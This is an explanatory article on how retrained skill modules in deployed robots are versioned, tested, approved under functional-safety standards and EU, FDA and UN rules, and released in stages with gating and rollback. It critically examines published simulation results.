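# Updating the skills of deployed robots: what makes a version change safe, and who approves it

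## Robot skill libraries and what an update changes

A robot's skill library is its set of learned controllers, called skills. Each skill produces one behaviour, such as reaching for an object or gripping it, and is usually a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers train each skill in simulation or on examples that people record while operating the robot by remote control. Other software on the robot runs the skills in sequence to carry out tasks.

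A researcher at Nomagic, which develops AI for warehouse robots, told Fortune (2026) that the usual methods of training robots reach about 80% accuracy on a fairly wide range of tasks, and that 80% is close to useless in a working warehouse. If a robot needs human help even once an hour, the savings from automation often disappear. Companies therefore usually keep retraining skills after the robot goes into service. Each retrained skill replaces one that daily work already depends on, and it is difficult to know when that replacement is safe.

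### What a skill consists of

Researchers often describe a skill as an *option*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition of an option as a triple (I, π, β). The initiation set I contains the states from which the skill may start. A state covers the robot's own position and what it senses around it. The policy π gives an action for each state. The termination function β determines, at each state, whether control returns to the program that called the skill. The paper calls a skill packaged in this way an Embodied Capability Module.

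A warehouse robot that moves items from a bin into a box might have four skills: reach, grasp, lift and place. The grasp skill might be able to start in any state where the open gripper is within a few centimetres of an item. Its policy closes the two fingers, and the termination probability β switches from 0 to 1 once they hold the item firmly.

A composition is a sequence of skills that completes a task, here (reach, grasp, lift, place). Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) use the same four phases in their simulations in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, where each skill runs until its termination condition is met and the next one takes over. The hand-off is that moment and the state of the world at the time. It works only if lift can start from the state in which grasp stops. If an item sits crooked between the fingers, the grasp may count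 as finished even though the item is badly positioned for a lift. In *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of robots directed by large AI models, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out that returning control too late lets a failing action continue, while returning it too early cuts off an action that would have succeeded.

The stopping rule is easy to leave out, and performance can suffer badly without it. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues discovered that their simulated system had none and that a step counter switched control from one module to the next. Among episodes that reached the target position at some point, this rotation of four policies still held the position at the end in 2.3%, compared with 73.4% for a single policy with the same total training budget. Each of the four modules had learned the whole task, so the experiment did not test separate reach, grasp,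 lift and place skills. But when the researchers restored a termination condition, the share of episodes that held the position rose in every training run.

One skill normally serves several tasks. The warehouse robot may use the same grasp skill to pack orders, restock shelves and sort returns, so a new version of that skill changes all three compositions at once. If each of the four skills has four versions, the library holds 16 skill versions but allows 256 possible compositions, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

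Commercial libraries of this kind exist. Ambi Robotics, a Californian maker of parcel-handling systems, licenses what it describes as a growing library of skills, among them picking, placement and inspection, for use on other companies' hardware. All of them run on one shared model, which the company refines with data from its fleet. (Separate networks and a shared model differ in how far a change can spread.)

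### What changes in the weights

A skill's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The incumbent is the version now in service, and a candidate is a proposed replacement. Candidates come about in three ways.

In fine-tuning, engineers continue training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. The network's layout and its place in the composition usually stay the same, while the weights change, perhaps all of them, most by small amounts. Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose robot models, released its model π0 expecting that users would mostly fine-tune it with small to medium amounts of data from their own robots. The company now also offers fine-tuning as a hosted service. According to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the customer uploads data, starts the fine-tuning on computers that the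 company manages, and runs the resulting model over a network connection.

Adding new demonstrations changes the training data but not the training method. People record more examples of the task, especially the parts that go wrong, and engineers retrain the skill on the larger set. In *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, an article about the hosted service in the Japanese outlet WirelessWire News, 中村 (2026) suggests that if a laundry robot often fails to grasp a garment, the company using it could collect more demonstrations of that movement and retrain the skill. The skill keeps its name and purpose, but any of its weights can change, including those that govern garments it already handled well.

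Retraining can change a skill greatly even when nobody intends it to. To imitate repeated retraining, Qin and colleagues, in *Regression Test Selection*, trained four versions of each skill, varying only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They then gave each version sole control of a simulated task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. The four versions of the reach skill succeeded in 3%, 5%, 27% and 88% of episodes. All four had learned from scratch by trial and error, so a fine-tuned copy of a skill that already works well would presumably differ less from the original.

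Adapting a skill to a new site or tool starts with a change outside the skill. Qin and colleagues give the examples of a grasping model that needs retraining when a new gripper arrives and a navigation system that needs retraining when somebody remaps the site. If the warehouse replaces its two-finger gripper with a suction cup, the task stays the same, and reach, lift and place keep their weights. Almost everything else about grasp changes. A command to close the fingers no longer means anything, and β has to depend on air pressure instead of finger force. The item now hangs from its top face, so lift starts from a state that its training may never have included.

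An update can change which sensor readings a skill uses. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a new version of the package-handling policy on the company's humanoid robot that also takes force readings as input, so that it can respond to contact. The extra input requires new weights in the network, and the two versions can react differently to the same package.

In practice these routes overlap. A company that adapts a skill to a suction cup will probably fine-tune it on new demonstrations. Distinguishing the routes is useful mainly because each calls for a different check: whether fine-tuning has disturbed old behaviour, whether the added data is good, or whether the changed skill still works with the unchanged skills around it.

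### Updates in service, and who makes them

Two customers of Physical Intelligence (2026) have described such updates on robots at work. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in American warehouses, has used three generations of the underlying model, π0, π0.5 and π0.6, at its customers' sites. It reports higher throughput and reliability with each, and one full shift in which the robot worked on its own 96.4% of the time. When the model fails, a remote team steps in, and the record of its help becomes training data for the next version. Weave, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, compared two versions of π0.6 and found that adding Weave's own data to the model's initial training cut missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by half. Both versions were called π0.6, so a version name does not always identify a single set of weights. These are the companies' own figures,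 on a page that promotes the model, but their accounts leave little doubt that some firms already update working robots' skills routinely.

Several parties can be involved with one robot. The maker builds the robot or trains its skills, the integrator fits it into a workplace, and the deployer operates it there. At Ultra's sites, Physical Intelligence makes the model, Ultra makes the robot and fits it into an existing workstation, and the warehouse company has the robot in its building. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* (2026) expects hosted models to increase this separation, since a young company can rent a strong model and concentrate on hardware or deployment. Customers of hosted models normally cannot access the weights. The party closest to the people around the robot may therefore know the least about what an update has changed, whatever each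 party's legal duties.

### How this differs from a software patch

When a programmer patches ordinary software, colleagues can compare the changed lines with the old ones and work out which other parts depend on them. A retrained skill, as Qin and colleagues put it, comes with no changelog. An engineer with both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other, but can't tell from the resulting very long list of small numbers what the robot will do differently.

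This removes one of the main ways to avoid rerunning every test after a change. In ordinary code, dependency analysis can identify the tests that an edit might affect, so developers can safely skip the rest. Qin and colleagues note in *Regression Test Selection* that no comparable guarantee exists for a change in weights, and that only experiment can show whether skipping a test was safe.

Some robots have skills that people can read. In their survey, Qin and colleagues use "skill" to mean notes and short programs that an AI model loads or calls without changing its weights. Engineers can compare two versions of such a program line by line. The skills discussed here are learned controllers, whose behaviour is encoded in their weights.

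Testing a robot skill also differs from unit testing, which compares a program's output on a fixed input with the right answer. A grasp skill has no single right answer, and no two items lie in the bin in quite the same way, so testers run many attempts and estimate the success rate. For the best reach skill in the peg-in-hole experiment, 88 successes in 100 episodes gave a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 94%. A trial of that size could fail to detect that a candidate is several percentage points worse than the version it would replace.

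Some faults appear only in the field. The test bin holds items the testers thought of, but a real bin will eventually contain something they didn't, such as a glossy bag under low evening light. Ordinary software also fails in ways its testers missed, but an engineer can usually trace the failure to a line of code and correct it. In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues never change the planner that selects the skills, so any new behaviour must come from a new skill version. This identifies which version is at fault, but not why it fails.

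Qin and colleagues acknowledge that software companies already manage learned models with version numbers, validation checks and a way to return to the previous release. Robots differ because their mistakes are physical, and some can't be undone.

### Worse at the task, or more dangerous

A regression is a loss that an update causes in something that worked before. Qin and colleagues define it by task success. Let ρ be the share of attempts in which a composition completes its task from a fixed range of starting states, and let grasp′ be the candidate. The update is a regression if

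ρ(reach, grasp′, lift, place) < ρ(reach, grasp, lift, place).

A computer can check this definition thousands of times overnight, but it leaves out harm to people. A candidate grasp skill might pick up more items because it moves faster or presses harder. That counts as an improvement on this measure, even though the skill is now more dangerous to a worker who reaches into the bin at the wrong moment. Conversely, a skill that becomes slower and gentler may fail more often without endangering anyone. Greater danger to people is a separate kind of regression, and detecting it takes separate measurements, such as contact force, speed near a person, or how often the robot drops something heavy.

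Most experiments on skill updates measure only task success. *Regression Test Selection* records success, except on two tasks where no skill ever succeeded, for which it uses the simulator's reward score. The results from Ultra and Weave cover autonomy, throughput, missed grasps and interventions. Interventions at Weave also concern the quality of the work, since they consist of a remote specialist correcting a bad fold. *Evolving Skill Modules* also counts how often the robot breaks set limits, for example by entering a forbidden zone, but in a simulator with no people in it. A finding that an update "caused no regression" is therefore normally about productivity.

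### The deployer's question

Suppose the maker delivers a candidate grasp skill for the suction cup. The deployer has to decide whether it may run in this building, near these workers, in every task that uses grasp, and what evidence would be enough to approve it. Refusing all updates would fail here, because the current skill's weights are for a gripper that the robot no longer carries. Qin and colleagues observe that research in effect refuses all updates when it treats the skill library as fixed. Accepting every update is no better, because three of the four reach skills in the peg-in-hole experiment would have been poor replacements for the fourth.

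Three main answers fall between these extremes. A responsible person or authority can approve each change, or approve certain kinds of change in advance. The deployer can release the new version in stages, monitor it, and return to an earlier version if it performs badly. Or engineers can add a layer between the skills and the motors to block actions outside set limits, whichever version is running. All three depend partly on trials of the new version.

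## Approving each change, or approving kinds of change in advance

Safety engineers have traditionally approved changes to dangerous machines one at a time. Their field, functional safety, deals with the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people from being hurt, such as the circuit that stops a robot when a worker opens the gate of its cell. Each new version of such a part needs its own evidence, which is slow for a company that often retrains its robots' skills. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles have developed an alternative, in which an authority approves certain kinds of change, or the process for making them, before the changes exist.

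### Why a new version needs new evidence

Suppose the warehouse's grasp skill has run for a year without hurting anyone, and the maker now delivers a new version fine-tuned on a few hundred new demonstrations. The safe year is evidence for the new version's safety only if both versions behave alike wherever a person could get hurt. Nobody can establish that by reading the weights, and the new version might match the old one in the first thousand situations compared and differ in the next. A shared training method is also weak evidence that they behave alike, because the four reach skills in the peg-in-hole experiment differed so much.

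Wrongly accepting a dangerous candidate is also much worse than wrongly refusing a good one. A wrong refusal loses the deployer some productivity until the next candidate arrives, but a dangerous version may injure a worker, and going back to the old version doesn't undo the injury. It therefore seems reasonable to make the person who proposes a change show that it is safe, and to treat the candidate as untested until then.

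### Impact analysis and revalidation

The best-known procedure of this kind is in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission. A change begins with a written request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it might affect. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to identify which safety functions the change could disturb, repeating as much of the original hazard and risk analysis as necessary. An authorised person uses the result to decide whether the work may go ahead. If the change affects functional safety, the engineers repeat development from the earliest stage it affects, including the final validation.

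For software, the standard's 2010 edition recommends rechecking the changed module in every case. It also recommends either revalidating the complete system or running regression tests on selected functions, and this recommendation gets stronger as the required reliability of the safety function rises. Nobody can tell in advance which tests a change in weights might affect, so the impact analysis for a learned skill leads to full revalidation, which means rerunning the end-to-end test of every task that uses the changed skill.

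IEC 61508 covers systems that carry out safety functions, which a grasp skill normally doesn't do. A separate safety controller monitors the gate and limits the speed. But the engineers who chose those safety functions made assumptions about how the robot would move. The assumption that the arm stays below a set speed holds for any new skill if the safety controller enforces that limit. The engineers may also have left out a barrier because the old skill never swung a carton over the walkway. A new skill that does so makes their assumption false, even though every safety function still works. An impact analysis for a skill update could usefully start by listing these assumptions.

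In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The second part covers the whole application, which includes the robot, its gripper, its task, the items it handles and the space around it. The integrator assesses the application's risks and chooses protective measures to match. After a change that affects the risk assessment, such as a heavier load or a different gripper, the integrator or the user has to review the assessment, then verify and validate the affected measures again.

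Replacing the two-finger gripper with a suction cup would clearly count, since a suction cup can drop its load when the air supply fails. A round of fine-tuning with the same gripper is much less clear. Many robot controllers compute a checksum over their safety settings, so a technician can see that someone has changed a speed limit or a forbidden zone. New skill weights normally leave the checksum unchanged. Standards may take time to cover such cases. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

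### When EU law counts an update as a substantial modification

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will govern the safety of machines newly sold or put into service in the EU, including industrial robots. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers will have no transition period in which to choose between the new rules and the old directive.

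Before selling a machine, the manufacturer shows through a conformity assessment that it meets the Regulation's safety requirements. A later change calls for a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*. All of the following conditions have to hold:

- Somebody changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
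- The change affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The hazard or risk requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or else new measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

A new set of weights is a change by digital means. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a candidate grasp skill squeezes harder, which raises the risk to a worker's hand, but the existing light curtain still stops the robot before a hand reaches the bin. Nobody needs to add a guard, so the update isn't a substantial modification. With the suction cup, the robot might carry heavy cartons above a walkway, and the integrator might have to add a scanner that stops the arm when somebody passes underneath. Connecting the scanner would require modifying the safety control system, so this change would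 be a substantial modification unless the manufacturer had planned for it. Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine.

This test is much more permissive than the functional-safety rule. An update can make every earlier trial of a skill irrelevant and still need no new conformity assessment. But a manufacturer who has reason to believe that a machine no longer conforms must still correct, withdraw or recall it. Someone must also determine whether the test's conditions hold. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

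The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), reduce the work further by stating that a person who substantially modifies one machine in a larger assembly should not have to repeat tests on machines the modification doesn't affect. It is easier to decide whether a modification affects a conveyor next to a robot than whether a changed grasp skill affects the lift skill that takes over from it. The exemption also mentions only machines, not software inside a machine. Another recital calls on manufacturers to assess all interactions between a machine's components.

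### Self-evolving behaviour and the record of versions

The Machinery Regulation has an additional rule for machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, for example by recognising people and stopping the arm. The manufacturer can't assess it alone. A notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products, must take part. The rule would not normally cover a grasp skill that only picks up items.

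Intertek (2025), another testing company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", and argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. A machine-learning engineer would probably take it to mean a system that keeps learning while it works. The warehouse robot isn't self-evolving on that reading, because its weights stay fixed between updates and people decide when to replace them. If the term also covers behaviour that a machine acquired in training, it could apply to the robot from its first day.

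Under the Regulation, control systems that do count as self-evolving, and operate with some autonomy, must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. For control systems in general, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

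The Regulation also requires the control system to log the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine has gone on the market or into service, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. The machine must also collect evidence of modifications to its installed software or configuration. This second duty covers more than safety software, so a new grasp skill may be left out of the five-year log but should still be recorded. The record ought to identify the weights themselves, perhaps by a short code computed from the file, because Weave's two versions of π0.6 had different weights under the same name.

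Industry groups wanted more time to meet these duties. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) said that the requirements were unclear and that the standards would not arrive until late 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both a delay and a separate industry request to postpone independent assessment of self-evolving safety systems. When the EU amended the Regulation in July 2026, it did not change the start date for any of these provisions.

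### What full revalidation costs

With four versions of each of its four skills, the packing task has 256 possible compositions. If a trial takes one minute and each composition gets 100 trials (a number chosen only for illustration), testing them all takes 25,600 minutes, or almost 18 days of continuous work by one robot. A fifth version of grasp adds 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 compositions and about four and a half days of testing for this task alone.

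A single deployer would rarely have to test this many compositions. If the warehouse runs one version of each skill, a new grasp skill produces just one new composition for each task that uses it. Testing those for packing, restocking and sorting would take five hours at the same rate. The larger count matters to a maker whose customers run different combinations, some because they postponed an update and others because their site needed its own version. Such a maker can limit the testing by supporting only a few combinations.

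Preparation, staff time and review add to the delay, and delay can itself put workers at risk. If the current version drops a heavy item once a week and the new one would drop fewer, each week of revalidation keeps workers exposed to the worse version. Strict approval protects people best when the version already in service is acceptably safe. It also gives makers a reason to release improvements in large, infrequent updates, which are harder to analyse than small ones.

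### Approving a plan before the version exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. A company that retrains software for detecting strokes on brain scans might otherwise have to apply for a new authorisation after each significant change. In 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software. A plan has three parts:

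- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company intends to make, such as retraining the software to read images from another make of scanner.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update reaches users.
- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

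The company then doesn't need a new application for a change that follows the plan. If a retrained version misses its pass marks, the company may not release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary rules. This approach is faster, and it also makes the company commit to pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't lower them later to release a version it has already paid for.

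UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates for cars and other road vehicles, requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system, valid for up to three years. The manufacturer has to use that system to record software versions, identify other parts of the vehicle that depend on the updated one, and check that the update is compatible with each vehicle that will receive it. It also has to determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's official approval. If so, the manufacturer has to return to the approval authority before releasing the update.

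A robot maker could copy much of this, especially the version records and the dependency check. Deciding what an update affects would still be difficult. A database can show that lift runs after grasp, but not whether the new grasp skill leaves items at an angle that lift can handle.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also provides for planned changes. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. When a system continues to learn in service, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A skill that engineers retrain at their office and install every few months may not "continue to learn" in this sense. Its provider has a better argument under the Act's general definition of substantial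 modification, which excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "substantial modification" differently. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change qualifies if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose, even if it doesn't create a need for a new guard. The grasp skill that squeezes harder could therefore be a minor change under the Machinery Regulation but a substantial modification under the AI Act, if the AI Act's test applied to it.

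### What the 2026 omnibus changed for machinery

Article 43(4) of the AI Act probably no longer applies to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. According to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a handful of the Act's articles still apply to AI systems that are high-risk because of their role in a Section B product, and Article 43 isn't among them. The wording of Article 43(4) hasn't changed, so it remains relevant to products in Section A, such as lifts.

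EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer will not, in principle, have to carry out a separate AI Act assessment for its machine. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own obligations begin for high-risk AI in regulated products. The obligations for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act begin on 2 December 2027.

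The Commission's instructions do not mention Article 43, so it does not have to copy the exemption for pre-determined changes. But they do include the article on quality management, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. Robot providers might therefore have to plan updates without getting the exemption that the AI Act gives to pre-determined changes.

Many grasp skills will not be high-risk. According to a recital of the omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. However, under a new paragraph in the AI Act, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A skill that handles paperbacks inside a fenced cell should not be a safety component, but one that carries car batteries past workers could be. High-risk status under this part of the Act also depends on whether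 the product needs an independent assessment, and most warehouse robots do not need one.

For now, approval in advance for a robot skill in the EU depends mainly on a short phrase in the Machinery Regulation, under which a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification. According to the recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market.

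This is much less specific than the FDA's procedure. The Regulation sets no detailed format or pass marks for planned updates. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an authority may not read the plan unless it asks for the file. A manufacturer could write that it "will retrain the grasp skill periodically" and claim that it had foreseen every later version. An authority could reasonably answer that nobody can assess the risk of an update from that sentence. The Commission's guide may settle how much detail is enough. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the guide's working groups cover both substantial modification and AI-powered safety functions.

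### A plan for the grasp skill

Suppose the maker wants permission to fine-tune the grasp skill for new packaging while keeping the same two-finger gripper. A plan that follows the FDA's model might contain the following (the figures are invented).

| Element | Content for the grasp skill | When somebody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | New demonstrations from this site and this gripper, with items up to 5 kg; the old demonstrations stay in the training set | Before retraining |
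| Fixed limits | Same network layout and sensors; grip force up to 40 newtons and a set maximum arm speed, both enforced by a separate controller | Layout before retraining, force and speed at any time |
| Tests | End-to-end trials of packing, restocking and sorting, with old and new items; measurements of force, speed and drops as well as task success | After retraining, before release |
| Stop conditions | Any unexpected contact with a person, any drop of an item over 2 kg, or two failed candidates in a row | During testing and in service |

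This plan does not cover the suction cup, which would need a separate assessment. Updates stop after two failed candidates in a row, because this suggests the plan's assumptions about retraining were wrong. If a stop condition occurs in service, the robot would return to the incumbent version until somebody has reviewed the case.

The tests need to compare every candidate with the version that the authority first approved. If each candidate only had to come within two percentage points of the version before it, ten updates could lower the success rate by twenty points without a single failed test.

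### Whether anyone can bound the effects of retraining

Before retraining, a reviewer can check the data, the method and the limits, but not the new version's behaviour, which these do not determine. The four reach skills in the peg-in-hole experiment would all have satisfied a plan that specified only the data and the training method. Fine-tuning should make the result vary less, but a safety case needs a definite limit on how much it can vary.

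Engineers could try to limit how far the new version departs from the old one. Suppose they could guarantee that, in any given state, one command from the candidate moves the gripper to within a distance ε of where the incumbent would have moved it. This covers only one step. The small difference changes what the camera records next, and so the next command. If each step multiplies the existing gap by at most k and adds at most ε, the gap after H steps is at most

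ε(1 + k + k² + … + k^(H−1)) = ε(k^H − 1)/(k − 1), for k ≠ 1.

With ε = 1 mm and H = 100 steps, the gap stays below 10 mm if k is 0.9 because the robot's feedback corrects small errors. If k is 1.05, the bound is about 2.6 metres, which is more than many robot arms can reach, so the guarantee is useless. In free air, k may well be below 1, but when the fingers touch a slippery bag, a difference of a millimetre can decide whether the robot holds the item or knocks it away. The bound is therefore likely to be weakest during the grasp, which is the skill's purpose. A useful value of ε is also hard to obtain, because worst-case calculations for large networks usually give values that are far too big.

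A reviewer can confirm a limit before the model is retrained if a separate controller enforces it. If the controller works, grip force stays below 40 newtons whatever the model's weights are. But the controller can't ensure that the robot keeps hold of a carton, and a dropped carton can hurt someone even when grip force is within the limit.

The medical comparison is weaker than it first appears because a grasp skill's actions affect everything the robot senses afterwards. A program that reads brain scans doesn't change the scans, so the company can run each new version on thousands of stored images with known diagnoses and see exactly what it would have answered. Uncertainty about retraining therefore matters less. For a grasp skill, stored recordings can test the first reaction to a scene, but testing the rest of the attempt requires a simulator or a robot.

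Each version of a robot skill therefore still needs its own evidence, even under a plan approved in advance. The plan can set which results will keep a candidate out of service, and it can spare the authority from reviewing every set of results. This seems reasonable for fine-tuning on unchanged hardware, provided that each hazard that matters is either kept within an enforced limit or measured by the tests. If a hazard is neither limited nor measured, as with dropped cartons in a test that records only task success, the functional-safety engineers have the better argument, and somebody should examine the individual change.

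## Releasing in stages, watching, and rolling back

Many software engineers release new versions in stages because some faults appear only in the field. They start a version on work where a mistake would do little harm, and give it more as evidence of good behaviour accumulates. People or monitoring programs watch for problems throughout and can restore the old version.

The best-known form of staged release is the canary release. A company gives the new version to a small share of its users, compares their results with everyone else's, and extends the release if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the harm from a rare fault but also delays its discovery. Suppose a warehouse has twenty robots, and a new version has a fault that makes a robot drop a heavy item once in every 1,000 hours of work (an invented figure). If all twenty robots run the new version, the warehouse can expect two drops in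 the first 100 hours. If only one robot runs it, the expected number is 0.1, but the chance of seeing the fault in that time is also only about 10%.

A site with a single robot can't divide the work like this, because two versions can't control the same arm at once. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason robots need their own release process. It also points out that web companies monitor error rates and response times, which would not reveal that a robot had begun to grip too hard. The paper proposes a series of stages for one robot, built around a promotion gate, a check that a new version must pass before it enters service.

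### Four compatibility checks

The gate relies on four checks of whether the candidate fits the robot it would run on:

- The interface check compares the candidate's inputs, outputs, starting and finishing conditions and software dependencies with the incumbent's. A grasp skill that now needs force readings would fail on a robot without a force sensor.
- The policy check concerns the robot's operating rules, such as forbidden zones, and has nothing to do with the policy π inside a skill. It identifies any new permissions the candidate needs and estimates how many of its possible modes of operation the existing rules constrain.
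- The behaviour check compares recorded runs of both versions on six measures: success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies, and how often the robot had to start a recovery procedure.
- The recovery check establishes whether the robot could still return to the incumbent, switch to a fallback, stop safely, and recognise that the candidate was failing.

What happens to a candidate depends on which check it fails. A candidate with an incompatible interface is rejected. One that the operating rules don't cover is rejected or sent to a person for review. One that behaves suspiciously stays in testing, and one with a weak recovery score may run only with rollback ready.

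Qin and colleagues use an imagined update to a grasp skill to show why success rates aren't enough. The new version raises grip force by 40% and leaves out a check that the gripper is aligned with the item. It grasps faster and succeeds more often, and no single action exceeds the force limit. A canary release that tracked speed and errors would promote it. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18% of runs, and the rollback procedure depended on the missing alignment check. The behaviour and recovery checks could catch both problems.

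### From registration to rollback

The four checks belong to a process with seven stages, during which the candidate gradually gets more control.

| Stage | What happens | What the candidate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The maker enters the candidate in a version record, with its origin, permissions and dependencies | Nothing |
| Validation | The gate applies the four checks | Nothing |
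| Sandbox | The candidate performs set tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and tool failures | An isolated test system |
| Shadow running | The candidate receives the same live inputs as the incumbent, and a program compares their outputs | Nothing in the real task |
| Activation | The candidate replaces the incumbent, sometimes with restrictions | The robot |
| Monitoring | A program tracks success, anomalies and rule violations | The robot, provisionally |
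| Rollback | The incumbent returns, and the record keeps the candidate's history | Nothing |

The gate might activate the same candidate fully in simulation, restrict it on a real robot, and refuse it where people share the workspace. Riskier activations in a shared workspace also need human approval. After activation, the monitor can let the candidate continue, restrict it, alert somebody, or start a rollback. A rollback can remove the candidate from service completely, return it to testing, or limit it to places where mistakes matter less.

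### What the pipeline achieved in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested the pipeline in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with a robot arm that had skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They compared it with never updating the skills and with replacing each skill as soon as a new version existed. They ran each approach 15 times with different random seeds, and every run had six rounds of upgrades. These were the results for the last round:

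| | Never updating | Direct replacement | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a rule violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The paper concludes that the pipeline keeps most of the benefit of upgrading, but its averages support this only weakly. Direct replacement raised success by 7.4 percentage points over never updating, while the pipeline raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The runs varied a lot, and the difference in success between direct replacement and the pipeline was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The paper estimates that settling the question would take 25 to 30 runs. The experiment is better evidence that the pipeline keeps bad updates out than that it lets good ones in, since never updating was just as safe and almost as successful.

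Shadow running found problems that the sandbox had missed. It accounted for 40% of the regressions that either stage detected, including every case in which a candidate kept retrying under live timing. This percentage excludes regressions that both stages missed. The "live" inputs also came from a simulator, so the experiment compared two simulated tests, one with more realistic timing and context than the other.

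The paper also estimates the effect of removing stages, mostly by recalculating from the logs of the full pipeline. Without shadow running, 6.2% of activations would have been unsafe, compared with 12.5% without the sandbox and 16.7% with only the interface and policy checks. The sandbox therefore seems to have prevented more unsafe activations than shadow running did, although it is less realistic.

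### What counted as an unsafe activation

The drop from 60% unsafe activations to none depends on what counts as unsafe. Qin and colleagues define the rate as the share of activated candidates that cause unsafe execution, but their definition doesn't specify a contact force, speed or distance from a person at which execution becomes unsafe.

The 60% also seems to be a share of runs. Its standard deviation is 49 percentage points, which is what 15 runs produce if nine score 100% and six score 0%. So under direct replacement, nine of the 15 runs probably ended with an unsafe candidate in service. The rate had been 100% in the fourth round, so it depended heavily on when particular candidates happened to arrive.

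For each of the three skills, the researchers prepared six good candidates and eight faulty ones, and they designed the faults to violate the four checks. The gate was therefore scored largely on its own criteria. They acknowledge this problem and suggest that future tests use faults that arise in ordinary retraining and that nobody knew about when the gate was designed.

Validation stopped 18 of the 24 faulty candidates. Later stages reportedly caught the other six, whose scores were close to those of good candidates. The interface, policy and behaviour checks stopped six each. The recovery check stopped none, so the screening results provide no evidence that it works. Detection also depended strongly on the pass marks. When the researchers loosened all four by 10%, validation stopped only 37.5% of the faulty candidates, and when they tightened them by 10%, it stopped all of them.

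A strict gate can also refuse good updates. The main screening test accepted all 18 good candidates, but in another experiment, with different settings for different workplaces, the gate seems to have refused 54.4% of good candidates under the most relaxed setting and 64.4% under the setting for shared workspaces. The paper labels these figures false accepts, but its explanation describes refusals, and the gate rejected every faulty candidate in that experiment. A deployer who used the strictest setting might lose most of the improvements the maker sends.

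The figures for rule violations are more convincing because they measure what the simulated robot did after activation. Direct replacement led to roughly three times as many violations and near-violations as the pipeline. But these are violations of the same rules that the gate uses, and the simulator could not show whether anyone would have been hurt.

### How often a gate and a monitor make mistakes

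*Evolving Skill Modules*, from the same research group, tested a simpler gate on the simulated peg-in-hole task. The researchers trained the robot's four modules for 13 rounds in each of four runs with different seeds. In three rounds of each run, they replaced the new candidate with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to the weights of every module. The gate ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 new episodes each. It admitted the candidate if its average reward, the simulator's score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% below the incumbent's.

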